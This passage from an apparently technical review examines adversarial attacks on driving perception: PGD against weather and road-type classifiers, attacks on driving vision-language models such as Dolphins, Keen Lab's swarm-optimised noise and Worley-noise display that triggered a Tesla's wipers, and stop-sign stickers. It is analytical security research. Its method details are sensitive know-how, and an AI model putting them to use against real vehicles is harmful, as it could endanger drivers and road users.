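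A network's vulnerability could depend as much on its design as on the label. Roychowdhury and colleagues fed their networks hue as well as red, green and blue. Hue is unstable for grey. A pixel with the values 129, 128, 128 counts as red, and one with 128, 128, 129 counts as blue. On grey asphalt, an attacker could therefore shift hue across much of its range by changing 8-bit colour values by a single step. A real camera's noise has the same effect, however, so a network may learn to ignore hue there. The team did not attack their networks.

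The idea that weather and road-surface labels are especially vulnerable is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by training networks of the same design on the same frames, some to classify the weather or road surface and others to classify objects, then attacking them all with PGD at equal perturbation budgets. They would also have to match images by margin, because otherwise a large number of roads that are borderline between dry and damp could make the surface label look more vulnerable than it is.

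## Laboratory experiments: pixel-level attacks on driving images

Few researchers have attacked a weather or road-surface classifier directly. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews 237 papers published up to May 2025. Of these, 68 are on attacks, and only 19 of those 68 are specific to autonomous systems such as cars and robots, whatever the task. Published attacks on networks trained on RSCD or on BDD100K's weather tags are hard to find, and there may be none.

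Some papers with rain or fog in the title use weather to attack networks that perform tasks other than weather recognition. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) adjusts synthetic rain along the gradient until an ordinary image classifier fails, and *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* uses fog in a similar way.

### A direct attack on weather and road-type classifiers

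Apart from a test on a Tesla's rain score, the clearest direct evidence comes from Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*. They used PGD to attack classifiers for three sets of driving images, one from the CARLA driving simulator and two from real roads. The networks appear to be ResNet50s, a standard design.

| Images | Labels | Images per label | Accuracy before | Accuracy under PGD |
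|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (simulated) | sunny, light rain, heavy rain | 4,000 | 98.6% | 0% |
| RobotCar (real) | sunny, rain, snow | 2,000 | 95.6% | 69% |
| Road Traversing Knowledge, RTK (real) | asphalt, cobblestone, sand | 400 | 94.2% | 80% |

Assuming the attack did not affect images that were already misclassified, it changed every correct label in CARLA, about 28 per cent of correct labels in RobotCar and 15 per cent in RTK. The RTK labels describe road material, so the experiment has no results for dry, wet or icy roads.

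It's unclear why the networks did so much worse on the simulated images. One possible reason is that a simulator draws the same surfaces repeatedly, so fine patterns hardly vary between frames. Tanay and Griffin expect a classifier's boundary to tilt close to the images under that condition. The networks may also have had smaller margins on CARLA. Either way, the 0 per cent result is a poor guide to performance on real photographs.

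The strength of the attack is also uncertain, because the paper gives it only as "δ = 255". If that is a limit on each pixel value on the 0–255 scale, it allows any change to the image. But the paper's mathematics measures a perturbation by its total length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A total length of 255 on that scale equals 1 on the 0–1 scale, which fits the paper's certified guarantees for lengths of about 0.5 to 2.3. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, this is about two thirds of an 8-bit step per value, too small to see. The second reading seems more likely, but the results can't be confidently compared with those of an experiment at ε = 8/255.

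Yang and colleagues translated each label into a range of cornering stiffness, which is how much sideways force a tyre produces for a given slip angle. The range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian for sunny weather, 60,000 to 80,000 for light rain, 40,000 to 60,000 for heavy rain and 20,000 to 40,000 for snow. A controller then sets the highest safe speed. The attacker could raise the stiffness estimate to make the car drive too fast, or lower it to make the car drive needlessly slowly.

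The paper has no table of which label turned into which, though the numbers allow one deduction. An attack that only pushed stiffness up would leave sunny frames alone, since sunny is already at the top. Accuracy on CARLA could then not have fallen to zero. The accuracy figure must therefore include changes in the harmless direction, such as sunny to rain. For RTK, asphalt and cobblestone share the same range, 40,000 to 60,000, so an attack that swaps them counts as a success and does nothing to the car. (The paper also gives dry asphalt two different ranges, one as "sunny" and one as "asphalt".)

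Some attacks did affect the controller. An instability score that was 0 without an attack rose to 200 on CARLA, 61.5 on RobotCar and 37.5 on RTK. The efficiency attack had less effect. In the paper's tables, it cut the controller's speed from 29.42 to 27.36 on CARLA and from 28.46 to 25.35 on RobotCar. The text instead describes a fall from about 28 to 13 on CARLA, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

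Yang and colleagues also trained a version of each network to output a stiffness value instead of a label. PGD raised the mean squared error from 0.008–0.017 to 0.43–0.45, and the instability score reached 200 on all three datasets, including the real photographs, most of which had kept their labels under attack. A perturbation too small to move an image across the boundary between two labels still changes a continuous estimate.

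### Weather questions put to vision-language models

The next most relevant evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Some developers use them to describe a driving scene or choose a manoeuvre. Dolphins, one built for driving, has a benchmark with six groups of questions, including one about weather. Two papers from overlapping teams report a separate score for the weather questions.

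*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADvLM, a white-box attack. It uses another language model to reword each question several ways, picks the video frames on which the target model's attention differs most, and optimises one perturbation to work across all the rewordings and frames. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAD, which needs no access to the model it attacks. Both attacks used ε = 0.1.

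| Attack on Dolphins | How the attacker computes the perturbation | Weather score before | Weather score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | on Dolphins itself | 48.75 | 32.43 |
| ADvLM | on Dolphins itself | 48.75 | 31.09 |
| PGD | on DriveLM, another driving model | 48.75 | 48.01 |
| ADvLM | on DriveLM | 48.75 | 43.83 |
| FGSM | on another driving model | 51.14 | 71.59 |
| PGD | on another driving model | 51.14 | 48.89 |
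| CAD | on CLIP, which matches pictures to captions | 51.14 | 36.75 |

(The last three rows come from the 2025 paper, the others from the 2024 one.)

PGD using the model's own gradients cut the weather score by a third, and the more elaborate ADvLM cut it only slightly more. PGD perturbations computed on a different model barely changed it. An attacker without the model's weights therefore needs an attack like CAD, which makes CLIP match the image to a false description of the scene, reverses CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe, and moves the image's encoding away from that of the original image. CAD does not specifically target weather, so the drop in the weather score is a side effect.

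These numbers are not attack success rates. The 2025 paper's score combines accuracy with measures of wording and a rating by another language model, so it can fall because an answer is clumsy. Neither table shows whether "rainy" became "sunny" or the reverse. Dolphins scores only about 50 on weather even with clean images, so many of its answers are already too poor for an attack to make much worse.

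The weather score is also unsteady. Transferred FGSM raised it by 20 points, although the attack is meant to lower it. The benchmark's small size may be part of the reason. The attacked version that Wang and colleagues released contains 486 clean video questions, so if the six groups are equal, about 80 concern weather. CAD's result also depends on the model that guides it. Replacing CLIP with a similar model, BLIP, lowered the weather score to 28.39, while another, ALBEF, left it at 47.89.

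An ε of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than three times the 8/255 at which a pattern may begin to show on sky or clean asphalt. It lets a mid-grey pixel value of 128 become anything from 103 to 153. Wang and colleagues describe CAD's noise as subtle and imperceptible, which is doubtful at this size. At ε = 0.02, or about 5/255, a strengthened form of CAD reduced Dolphins' overall score from 44.88 to 40.48, but Wang and colleagues report no weather score at that ε.

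Attacks on these models also have to work when the question is reworded, a problem that doesn't arise with a plain classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested this on DriveLM, where PGD lowered the overall score by 14 points on the original questions but by less than 2 when averaged over five wordings of each. ADvLM lowered it by 17 points on the original questions and by less than 7 when averaged over the five wordings.

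Both teams also tested their attacks on driving. In the CARLA simulator, CAD lowered the driving score of the LMDrive model from 49.29 to 39.99. Zhang and colleagues added ADvLM's perturbations to the camera input of a real test vehicle under the command "go straight", and it left its route in 7 of 10 runs, compared with none of 10 without the attack. These results show that altered pixels can change how such a car drives, but they don't show that misjudging the weather played any part.

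A more recent attack, described in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026), perturbs selected frames and then the moving parts of the video. Its reported success rates on BDD100K videos are 71 per cent against Video-LLaVA, 84.2 per cent against Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2 per cent against Dolphins. These results are even less informative about weather, because the attack concentrates on objects found by a detector and deliberately neglects sky and background, where much of the evidence for weather lies.

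It also measures success by word overlap, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The road is wet and it is raining" and "Rain is falling on a wet street" overlap by only 17 per cent, though they mean the same thing. "The road ahead is dry" and "The road ahead is icy" overlap by 67 per cent. This measure can therefore count a harmless rewording as a successful attack and miss a change that matters for grip.

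Dolphins appears in all three papers and is also the main target in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Almost all the evidence on how attacks affect a model's answers about weather therefore comes from one model and one small benchmark.

### Attacking one task in a shared network

A car may compute its weather label from features that also serve other tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) tested how an attack on one task affects the others. The network, OmniDet, has a shared encoder (the early layers that turn an image into features) and separate output stages for four tasks: estimating distance, segmentation (labelling each pixel as road, vehicle and so on), finding moving pixels and detecting objects.

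They attacked 100 fisheye images from the test set, one task at a time, over 50 steps. The table gives their results for white-box, untargeted attacks. For distance, it shows the error relative to the network's original output, and for the other tasks, the percentage change in the usual accuracy measure. The last row shows the effect of a mild blur with no attack.

| Change to the image | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Object detection |
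|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on distance | 0.126 | −14% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Attack on segmentation | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Attack on motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Attack on detection | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |
| Blur only | 0.026 | −4.4% | −2.6% | −34.3% |

Every attack harmed the other tasks, but to different degrees. Attacking segmentation hurt detection nearly as much as attacking detection directly, but attacking detection barely affected segmentation. The motion task was the least affected when it wasn't the target, mainly because it compares two frames and the attack altered only one. The attacker's goal also mattered. When Sobh and colleagues tried to make near objects look far away, segmentation lost 40 per cent and detection 38.9 per cent, far more than when they only tried to make the distances wrong.

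The blur reduced detection performance by 34.3 per cent without any attacker, so this detector seems to suffer from almost any change to fine detail. This complicates the usual explanation that damage spreads between tasks because they share features. Random noise of the same size as each attack would have been a better control than the blur. The segmentation results are firmer evidence for the shared-features explanation, since the attacks on distance and motion reduced segmentation performance by 11 to 14 per cent and the blur reduced it by only 4.4 per cent.

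None of the four tasks is weather recognition. However, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (Ravi Kumar, 2021), a separate project on classifying weather and light levels took its training and model code from the OmniDet framework. The weather classifier therefore probably had a similar design, but this doesn't mean that it shared an encoder with the tasks that Sobh and colleagues attacked. The network of Ouattara and colleagues would be a better subject for the same test because its weather type, visibility and ground condition tasks share their early layers.

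An attacker could also try to avoid side effects by penalising changes to the other outputs. Sobh and colleagues left attacks on several tasks at once to future work. Until someone tries this, defences that look for inconsistent outputs across tasks rely on an unproven warning sign.

### PGD against a robot car's object detector

Al Islam and El-Wakeel attacked a different setup, in which a Duckiebot, a small robot car for model streets, sends its camera frames to a server and gets driving commands back. The server ran YOLOv8n, an object detector that they trained and tested on 2,414 frames from the robot. The attacks altered each frame before it reached the detector.

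Without an attack, 73 per cent of the detector's reports were correct (its precision) and it found 68 per cent of the objects present (its recall). At ε = 0.04, FGSM reduced precision to 38 per cent and recall to 46 per cent, while PGD reduced them to 22 and 15 per cent. At ε = 0.02, PGD often made the detector mistake stop signs, traffic lights and intersections for vehicles or background.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel didn't measure how PGD affected the robot's driving. They recorded its path and stops only while they delayed or dropped network messages. The robot stopped at all three stop signs with a delay of 100 milliseconds and at none with a delay of 150 milliseconds. They conclude that attacks on perception would make such instability worse, which is plausible, but they didn't test PGD and network disruption together. The paper is good evidence about an object detector but doesn't cover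 weather or road surface.

### What carries over to weather labels

PGD can be used against any network whose gradients the attacker can calculate, and the results on CARLA, RobotCar and RTK confirm that it can change weather and road-type labels. Success rates from other tasks don't apply to weather and road-surface recognition, however, for several reasons.

One is the number of classes. If the network is roughly linear around an image, the budget needed to push the correct class y below another class k is about

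εₖ ≈ (z_y − zₖ) / Σᵢ |∂(z_y − zₖ)/∂xᵢ|

where z are the logits. The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can close it. An untargeted attack needs only the smallest εₖ. Suppose an icy road leads "wet" by 2 and "dry" by 6, and the denominator is 510 in both cases. Then 1/255 is enough to get "wet", but "dry" takes at least 3/255.

With more classes, there is a greater chance that at least one εₖ is small. Nolte and colleagues used six surface classes, the classifiers that Yang and colleagues attacked had three each, and RSCD has 27. A network with all 27 classes will probably look more fragile than the same network with the classes merged into five, because changing its prediction from smooth dry asphalt to slightly uneven dry asphalt counts as a successful attack. For the same reason, high success rates on general image collections with hundreds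 of similar classes would exaggerate the danger to a five-label classifier.

Object detectors and weather classifiers also make different kinds of errors. A detector can fail by reporting nothing, as in many of the Duckiebot errors, but a weather classifier normally has to output some label. An attacker who suppresses "snow" therefore gets whichever label ranks next, which may still make the car drive cautiously. A weather label also depends on the whole frame, which could help or hinder an attacker, and the detection experiments can't show which.

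Image size can change the result by a factor of about two. The Duckiebot's 640-by-640-pixel frames have 4.7 times as many values as an RSCD patch. Under the square-root law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the same ε would move the scores about 2.2 times as far, all else being equal.

The Duckiebot sends JPEG images, but the attack altered them on the server after decompression, so the perturbation itself was never compressed. JPEG discards fine detail and might well erase a change of one 8-bit step, but it can't be relied on to erase a perturbation at ε = 0.1. When Wang and colleagues compressed their attacked images, Dolphins' overall score fell further, from 34.67 to 31.80. They attributed this drop to information lost in compression.

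### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment is not difficult. It would take two classifiers, one trained on RSCD merged into dry, wet, water, snow and ice, and one trained on BDD100K's weather tags. The researchers would test on stretches of road that the networks had never seen, and then:

1. Alter the image at its original size, round it to 8 bits, and only then let the software resize it.
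2. Run PGD at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with 50 steps and several random starts, and add random noise of the same size as a control.
3. Attack every correctly classified image once for each wrong label, and record its margin beforehand.
4. Repeat the test with perturbations computed on a second network, with JPEG compression, and with one fixed pattern over consecutive video frames.

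The main result would be a table with the true label down the side and the attacker's chosen label along the top. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018) includes a chart of this kind for satellite images. For road surfaces, each cell would show the attack's success rate and the resulting error in friction. The table below shows only the friction errors, calculated from the nominal coefficients in the earlier invented example (0.9 for dry, 0.6 for wet, 0.4 for water, 0.25 for snow and 0.1 for ice).

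| True label | to dry | to wet | to water | to snow | to ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | – | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| Wet | +0.30 | – | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.50 |
| Water | +0.50 | +0.20 | – | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Snow | +0.65 | +0.35 | +0.15 | – | −0.15 |
| Ice | +0.80 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.15 | – |

The car overestimates its grip in the ten cells with a plus sign. Yang and colleagues already sort wrong labels by this criterion for their defence. For a frame of light rain, they accept "heavy rain" or "snow" as safe and reject "sunny".

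With 300 images for each true label, a success rate near 50 per cent would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. This would require 6,000 targeted attacks per budget, a modest workload for a single graphics card. A second table, for untargeted attacks, would show which labels the classifier assigns when the attacker doesn't choose a target. Based on the theory, most images would probably move to a neighbouring label, such as from wet to water.

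If a perturbation of 2/255 changed the label from ice to dry on most images with large margins, and random noise did not, the concern about road-surface labels would be well founded, at least for an attacker who can write to the image in memory. If the successful attacks were mostly confusions between dry and wet on images with small margins, the attack would mostly be exploiting frames on which careful annotators might disagree. A high success rate that disappeared after rounding, compression or a few frames of driving would suggest a weakness in the network that is hard to exploit against a car.

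## A test on a production car: the Tesla rain classifier

In the experiments described so far, researchers attacked networks they had trained themselves or downloaded. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on the rain classifier of a car on general sale. The Chinese security team used a Tesla Model S 75 with version 2.5 of the computer for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, running software version 2018.6.1. Tesla has changed its rain detection several times since then, so the study describes an older system. It is still the most direct evidence that small pixel changes can alter a production car's rain classification and trigger a physical response.

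### How the car detected rain

Most cars with automatic wipers have an optical sensor that shines light at the windscreen and measures how much comes back. Raindrops reduce the reflection, and below a certain level the sensor turns on the wipers. Tesla has used a camera and a neural network instead since software update 2017.50.3. Tencent Keen Security Lab worked out the steps by examining the software:

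1. A fisheye camera with a 120-degree view photographs the scene through the windscreen, including any drops on the glass.
2. Software compresses the image's range of brightness, which is wider than the network can accept.
3. A network that Tesla called the rain classifier turns the image into a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of moisture on the windscreen.
4. A controller checks the score against thresholds, takes account of the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions, and chooses a wiper speed.
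5. The car's internal network carries the command to the wiper motor.

The rain classifier was separate from the large network that handled lanes and most other vision tasks. An attack on it therefore didn't show whether the same perturbation would disturb the rest of Autopilot.

The score is a weather label only in a loose sense, because it measures water on the glass. Spray from a lorry should raise it even on a dry day. It is also not a road-surface label, since a wet road under a clear sky should not raise it, and the study gives no evidence that the car used it to estimate grip.

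### An invisible change to the stored image

For the digital attack, the team intercepted the image just before it reached the rain classifier, replaced it with one of their own and read the resulting score. They counted an attack as successful if the score reached a threshold, and they give 0.25 as an example. It is unclear whether Tesla's controller used the same value.

The team had the network's files but treated it as a black box because they had no practical way to calculate gradients. Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic from 32-bit decimals to 8-bit whole numbers to make it faster, and some layers existed only as compiled code. The team tried existing black-box methods, which either estimate the gradient from many small trial changes or train a substitute network. Both needed too many trials, since the car took at least a second to score each image. If the network's input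 was about the size of the camera's images, 1,280 by 960 pixels, estimating the whole gradient with two trials per pixel would have taken at least four weeks.

The team turned to particle swarm optimisation, which searches for a good solution without gradients. Each "particle" was a complete noise pattern with the same dimensions as the image. They generated 50 patterns at random and improved them in rounds:

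1. Add each pattern to the image and have the car score the result.
2. Record the best version of each particle so far, p, and the best version that any particle has reached, g.
3. Move every particle some way towards both, then start again.

In the standard form of the algorithm, a particle at position x with velocity v moves as follows:

v′ = ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x′ = x + v′

Here ω sets how much of its previous motion the particle keeps, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle at rest adds 200 to some pixel value, while its own best version added 400 and the swarm's best subtracted 100. If c₁r₁ and c₂r₂ are both 0.5, the pulls are +100 and −150, so the particle now adds 150. The algorithm never measures how any single pixel affects the score. At one second per image, each round would take 50 seconds.

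In the team's published example, the rain score for a dry windscreen rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The team could "hardly tell the difference" between the original and altered images by eye. When they fed the altered image to the car with the wipers set to automatic, the wipers started and ran very fast.

If the score behaves like a two-class probability, this is a shift of about 6.0 in the raw score. A shift of 3.4 would have been enough to reach 0.25, so a weaker perturbation might also have worked. Random noise should shift the score very little by comparison, which fits the team's description of a score that started very low and climbed over several rounds. But they don't report the scores of the 50 starting patterns, which would have served as a control.

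The perturbation budget is also uncertain. The team limited the values in the starting noise to less than 1,000 on a 16-bit scale. If the image used all 65,536 levels, this equals about 4/255. But the team thought the camera was 12-bit, and if the image had only 4,096 levels, the limit would be about 62/255, which would normally be easy to see. The team doesn't say whether the limit also applied to the finished pattern. The claim that the change was imperceptible therefore depends on the researchers' own comparison of two pictures, with no test on other viewers.

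The study gives before-and-after scores for only one image, from one car with one software version, so there is no attack success rate. It doesn't show whether most dry-windscreen images were equally easy to change or whether the team had to look for a suitable one. It also doesn't show whether the noise would have worked on the next frame from a moving car.

The test covered only one kind of error, in which the classifier reports rain when it is dry. Hiding real rain would be more dangerous, since the wipers might stay off while the driver's view got worse. The swarm could search for a low rain score as easily as a high one, but it might not find one, because real drops cover much of the picture and change it strongly, and a small perturbation might not outweigh them.

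### A television in front of the car

The team could not reproduce the noise pattern physically, because it required control over every pixel that the camera recorded. They first tried confining the noise to a patch. The score was lower but still above the threshold, but they had no good way to reproduce the patch's shape and brightness in front of a real camera. Penalising the number of altered pixels didn't work well either.

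They then abandoned the digital pattern and started again with a picture on an electronic display. They used an optimisation algorithm to generate pictures, displayed them in front of the fisheye camera, and used the car's rain score to guide the search. The test therefore included any lens distortion or loss of detail in the camera from the start. The fisheye lens also made the display look much smaller in the image, so the picture could alter only a limited area of it.

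Salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of scattered black and white pixels, hardly raised the score in either grey or colour. The team suspected that the camera couldn't resolve such fine detail. They had more success with Worley noise, a texture that computer-graphics artists use to imitate stone, water or biological cells. To make it in its simplest form, a program scatters points at random over the picture and sets the brightness at each position x according to the distance to the nearest point:

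F(x) = minᵢ |x − pᵢ|

where the pᵢ are the scattered points. The picture is dark at each point and gets brighter with distance, up to a ridge halfway to the neighbouring point. The result is a field of rounded cells with sharp borders. With fewer points the cells are larger, so a program can make them coarse enough for a camera to record.

According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, the display had the same effect on the wipers as sprinkling water on the windscreen. The team suggested that the network mainly responded to texture, an idea also found in theories of why networks are vulnerable. The team did not report a score for the display.

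This was a physical attack with a visible pattern, so it doesn't show that an imperceptible change can still work after the camera captures it. The two results are easy to confuse because they appear in the same study and the wipers moved in both.

| | Noise in the stored image | Worley noise on a display |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to a person | Hardly, according to the team | Yes |
| Passed through the camera | No | Yes |
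| Reported score | 0.0113 to 0.8204 | None |
| Wipers started | Yes | Yes |
| Access needed to use it | The car's computer | A place in the camera's view |

It's also debatable how "adversarial" the picture on the display was. The Register's *FYI* (2019) described it as showing rain-like blobs, and Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* referred to images of water. If the computer-generated texture looked enough like drops, the network may have made much the same mistake as it would with a photograph of a wet windscreen. Salt-and-pepper noise failed, so not every busy picture would have worked. Showing a photograph of real drops on the same display would have tested whether the optimisation added anything.

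The team pointed out that an attacker could put a display beside the road or on the back of the car in front, and noted that many Chinese taxis already show advertisements in their rear windows. They don't report testing either arrangement. Using the display requires no access to the target car, but the team had to read the rain score inside a Tesla to develop the picture. Someone without that access could see only whether the wipers moved and how fast, which would slow the search for a working picture.

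The wiper tests didn't involve the car's speed or steering. In a separate test of lane recognition, the team needed conspicuous patches to hide a real lane line, but a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection were enough to create a false one. When Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping function, was on, the car followed the false line into the oncoming lane.

### Tesla's reply

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response alongside a summary of the research. Tesla objected that the team had placed a television directly in front of the windscreen, which was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", and denied that there was any safety or security issue. It added that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta and that customers could switch to manual control at any time. A spokesperson made a similar argument to The Register, which couldn't establish whether Tesla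 had fixed the wiper flaw. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was more generous and called the research "solid work". (Tencent, which owns the lab, was a Tesla shareholder at the time.)

Tesla was largely right about the consequences. Wipers running on dry glass are noisy and wear out their blades, but they don't change the car's course, and the driver can see what is happening. Tesla's objection to the television is also a fair criticism of the demonstration, though a display on the vehicle in front would be more plausible.

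The reply doesn't address the digital attack. An attacker with the access this attack requires could probably switch on the wipers directly, so the noise pattern is pointless for that purpose. But it shows that the network, which had passed Tesla's own tests, could still give a high rain score to a picture that looked dry.

Drivers were also less free to control the wipers manually than Tesla implied. Levin (2024), in *Why Are Tesla’s Automatic Wipers Such Garbage?*, reports that for years drivers had to leave the wipers on automatic to use Autopilot. Tesla appears to have dropped this requirement only shortly before his article.

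Tesla's rain classifier also detected rain falsely in ordinary driving. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in 2018 that the first version of the network had mistaken tunnels and smudges on the windscreen for rain. Owners reported wipers running fast in sunshine and barely moving in a downpour. These errors make the Worley result less surprising, since a network that mistakes a smudge for rain may be fooled without a carefully optimised picture. We can learn little from them about the invisible noise, because tunnels and smudges change the image a great deal.

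Sam Abuelsamid, a car-industry analyst whom Levin interviewed, saw the wipers' running without rain as a sign of wider weakness in Tesla's vision system, which might also brake for obstacles that aren't there. This inference is weak for the 2018 software, because the rain classifier was a separate network with a separate task, and the lane network was quite hard to fool when the team tried to hide a lane line.

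### Rain detection in Teslas since the study

The network the team attacked was probably out of use within a year of the study. Tesla released a replacement called "Deep Rain" in software version 2019.40.1.1. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla releases auto wiper update trained by new deep neural net*, Tesla had trained it on more than a million images to recognise water droplets and "additional weather cues". The car also recorded drivers' manual corrections to the wiper speed as further training data. In principle, someone could have poisoned this data with false corrections, although one owner's corrections would be a tiny share of the total.

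More data doesn't by itself make a network resistant to adversarial perturbations, and the new network still classified a single frame from a single camera. Not Tesla App's *Musk believes owners will see a big improvement* reports that Musk apologised for the wipers in 2023 and said Tesla would move to video from cameras all around the car. An attacker would then probably need a perturbation that works across several views and over time. A display in front of the windscreen might work less well if the side cameras showed a dry street.

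Complaints continued, and in April 2026 Tesla added a check that doesn't depend on cameras. A patent application, *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* (2026), describes how it could work. The car estimates the power lost to friction between blade and glass by measuring the electrical power going into the wiper motor, subtracting air drag and the losses in the motor and linkage, and allowing for changes in the blade's energy. The calculation uses roughly the middle two-thirds of each sweep, where the blade moves fastest and accelerates least. Friction on wet or icy glass can differ from friction on dry glass by a factor of more than three, so the estimate can confirm that the windscreen is wet or suppress a false detection.

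A patent application doesn't prove that a company uses the invention, and the published text of this one doesn't name Tesla. The link to Tesla comes from Yun-Ta Tsai, a senior AI engineer there, who wrote in a post on 10 April 2026 that "we have already implemented it to all fleet". Phonandroid's *Tesla règle enfin le défaut qui agaçait ses conducteurs* (2026) quotes the post. Tesla North's *Tesla “Solves” Auto Wipers* (2026) expresses less certainty that the update covered every hardware version.

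If the check works as the application describes, it would probably cut short both of Keen Lab's attacks. The false score might start the wipers, but the first sweep across dry glass would meet high friction, which manipulating the camera image can't change, and the car could then stop them. The check offers much less protection against an attack that hides rain, because it needs moving wipers to measure friction. It could help only if the wipers were already running when the attack began.

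None of these reports includes an adversarial test, so the robustness of the present system is unknown. Tesla seems to have limited confidence in it. The Model S manual, Tesla's *Wipers and Washers*, still labelled the automatic setting as beta in August 2026, more than seven years after Tesla used that label in its reply to Keen Lab. According to the manual, the wipers are set to automatic each time Self-Driving is switched on, though the driver can then change the setting.

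Rain detection may now affect more than the wipers. The patent application mentions that the Autopilot computer could limit the car's speed, end automated driving or warn the driver based on sensor data or wiper friction. TeslaMagz's *Tesla fixes automatic wipers with a new surround‑video vision system*, an article on a fan site, claims that Teslas already reduce their maximum speed in heavy rain, but gives no source. Tesla's release notes for version 15 of Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver-assistance software, do list improved speed handling in bad weather, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The same notes describe the driving network as end-to-end, so the car may adjust its speed without computing a separate rain score. In that case, an attacker who wanted the car to drive too fast in rain would have to attack the driving network itself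 rather than the rain classifier.

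## Physical experiments: attacks on the scene, the lens and the sensor

Other researchers who attack through a camera also use visible patterns, as Keen Lab did with its television display. They often disguise these patterns as graffiti or bad weather.

### What a pattern loses on the way to the network

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the main obstacles for an attacker who changes an object instead of a stored image. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, the attacker can't control the background, very faint patterns may not register on the sensor, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

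Distance alone removes a lot of detail. Suppose an object 1 metre wide spans 1,000 pixels in a camera's image when it is 1 metre away. A stop sign 76 centimetres wide would span about 500 pixels at 1.5 metres, 62 at 12 metres and 10 at 76 metres. At 12 metres, a detail 1 centimetre across would be smaller than a pixel and blend into its surroundings.

Marks on the road shrink even faster, because the camera sees them at a shallow angle. If f is the camera's focal length in pixels (1,000 here), h its height above the road and d the distance, a mark of length L along the road has a height in the image of about

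f·h·L / d²

With the camera 1.3 metres up, a 10-centimetre square 15 metres ahead is about 7 pixels wide and 0.6 pixels high. At 20 metres per second and 30 frames per second, the car moves 67 centimetres between frames, which shifts the square down by about 4 pixels.

A small shift can weaken an invisible perturbation, which depends on exact alignment. In the invented wet/dry classifier described earlier, if neighbouring weights were unrelated, a pattern shifted by one pixel would match the signs of the weights only by chance, and the score would hardly change. Blur also weakens the perturbation because it averages raised pixel values with lowered ones.

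Camera noise may hide the adversarial pattern from a person, but it does little to weaken the pattern's effect on the classifier's score.

The camera's processing causes further losses. Automatic exposure changes the pattern's contrast as the daylight changes. Most colour cameras measure only red, green or blue at each point on the sensor, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring points. About two thirds of the colour values are therefore estimates that an attacker outside the camera can't set independently. Compression may then discard some of the remaining fine detail. Large shapes with strong contrast survive these steps best, but people can see them.

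### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues included these losses in their search for a pattern. They looked for the perturbation δ that minimised

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + averageᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), t)

The mask M confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. J is low when the classifier f gives the attacker's label t a high probability. The average covers many images xᵢ of the sign, including photographs from different distances and angles and versions cropped or brightened by software. Tᵢ moves the stickers to match the sign's position in xᵢ. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

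To decide where to put the stickers, the team first optimised changes across the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured few changes. They then placed the stickers where the changes were concentrated and shaped them to look like graffiti or abstract art.

The researchers tested the attack on two classifiers they had trained, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs. The attack succeeded only if the classifier read the stop sign as a particular speed limit.

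| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in the lab | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract-art stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

Each lab figure comes from 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). The graffiti stickers failed in five of them, all at 10 feet or less, by which point an approaching car should already have started braking. For the moving tests, the team filmed with a phone from a car driving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame.

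Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the classifiers and cropped every image by hand. When they used a rougher automatic crop instead, the abstract-art stickers made the American classifier label the sign as the chosen speed limit in 70 per cent of cases, and the German one in 60 per cent. A car has to find the sign for itself, and can combine evidence from many frames. They cite another team's finding that object detectors of the time resisted altered signs, and their own later work in which improved stickers fooled a detector.

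The 84.8 per cent figure therefore comes from a research classifier, not from the sign recognition of a car on sale. Keen Lab came closer to testing a commercial system when its stickers on the ground led a Tesla into the oncoming lane, but that attack targeted lane recognition.

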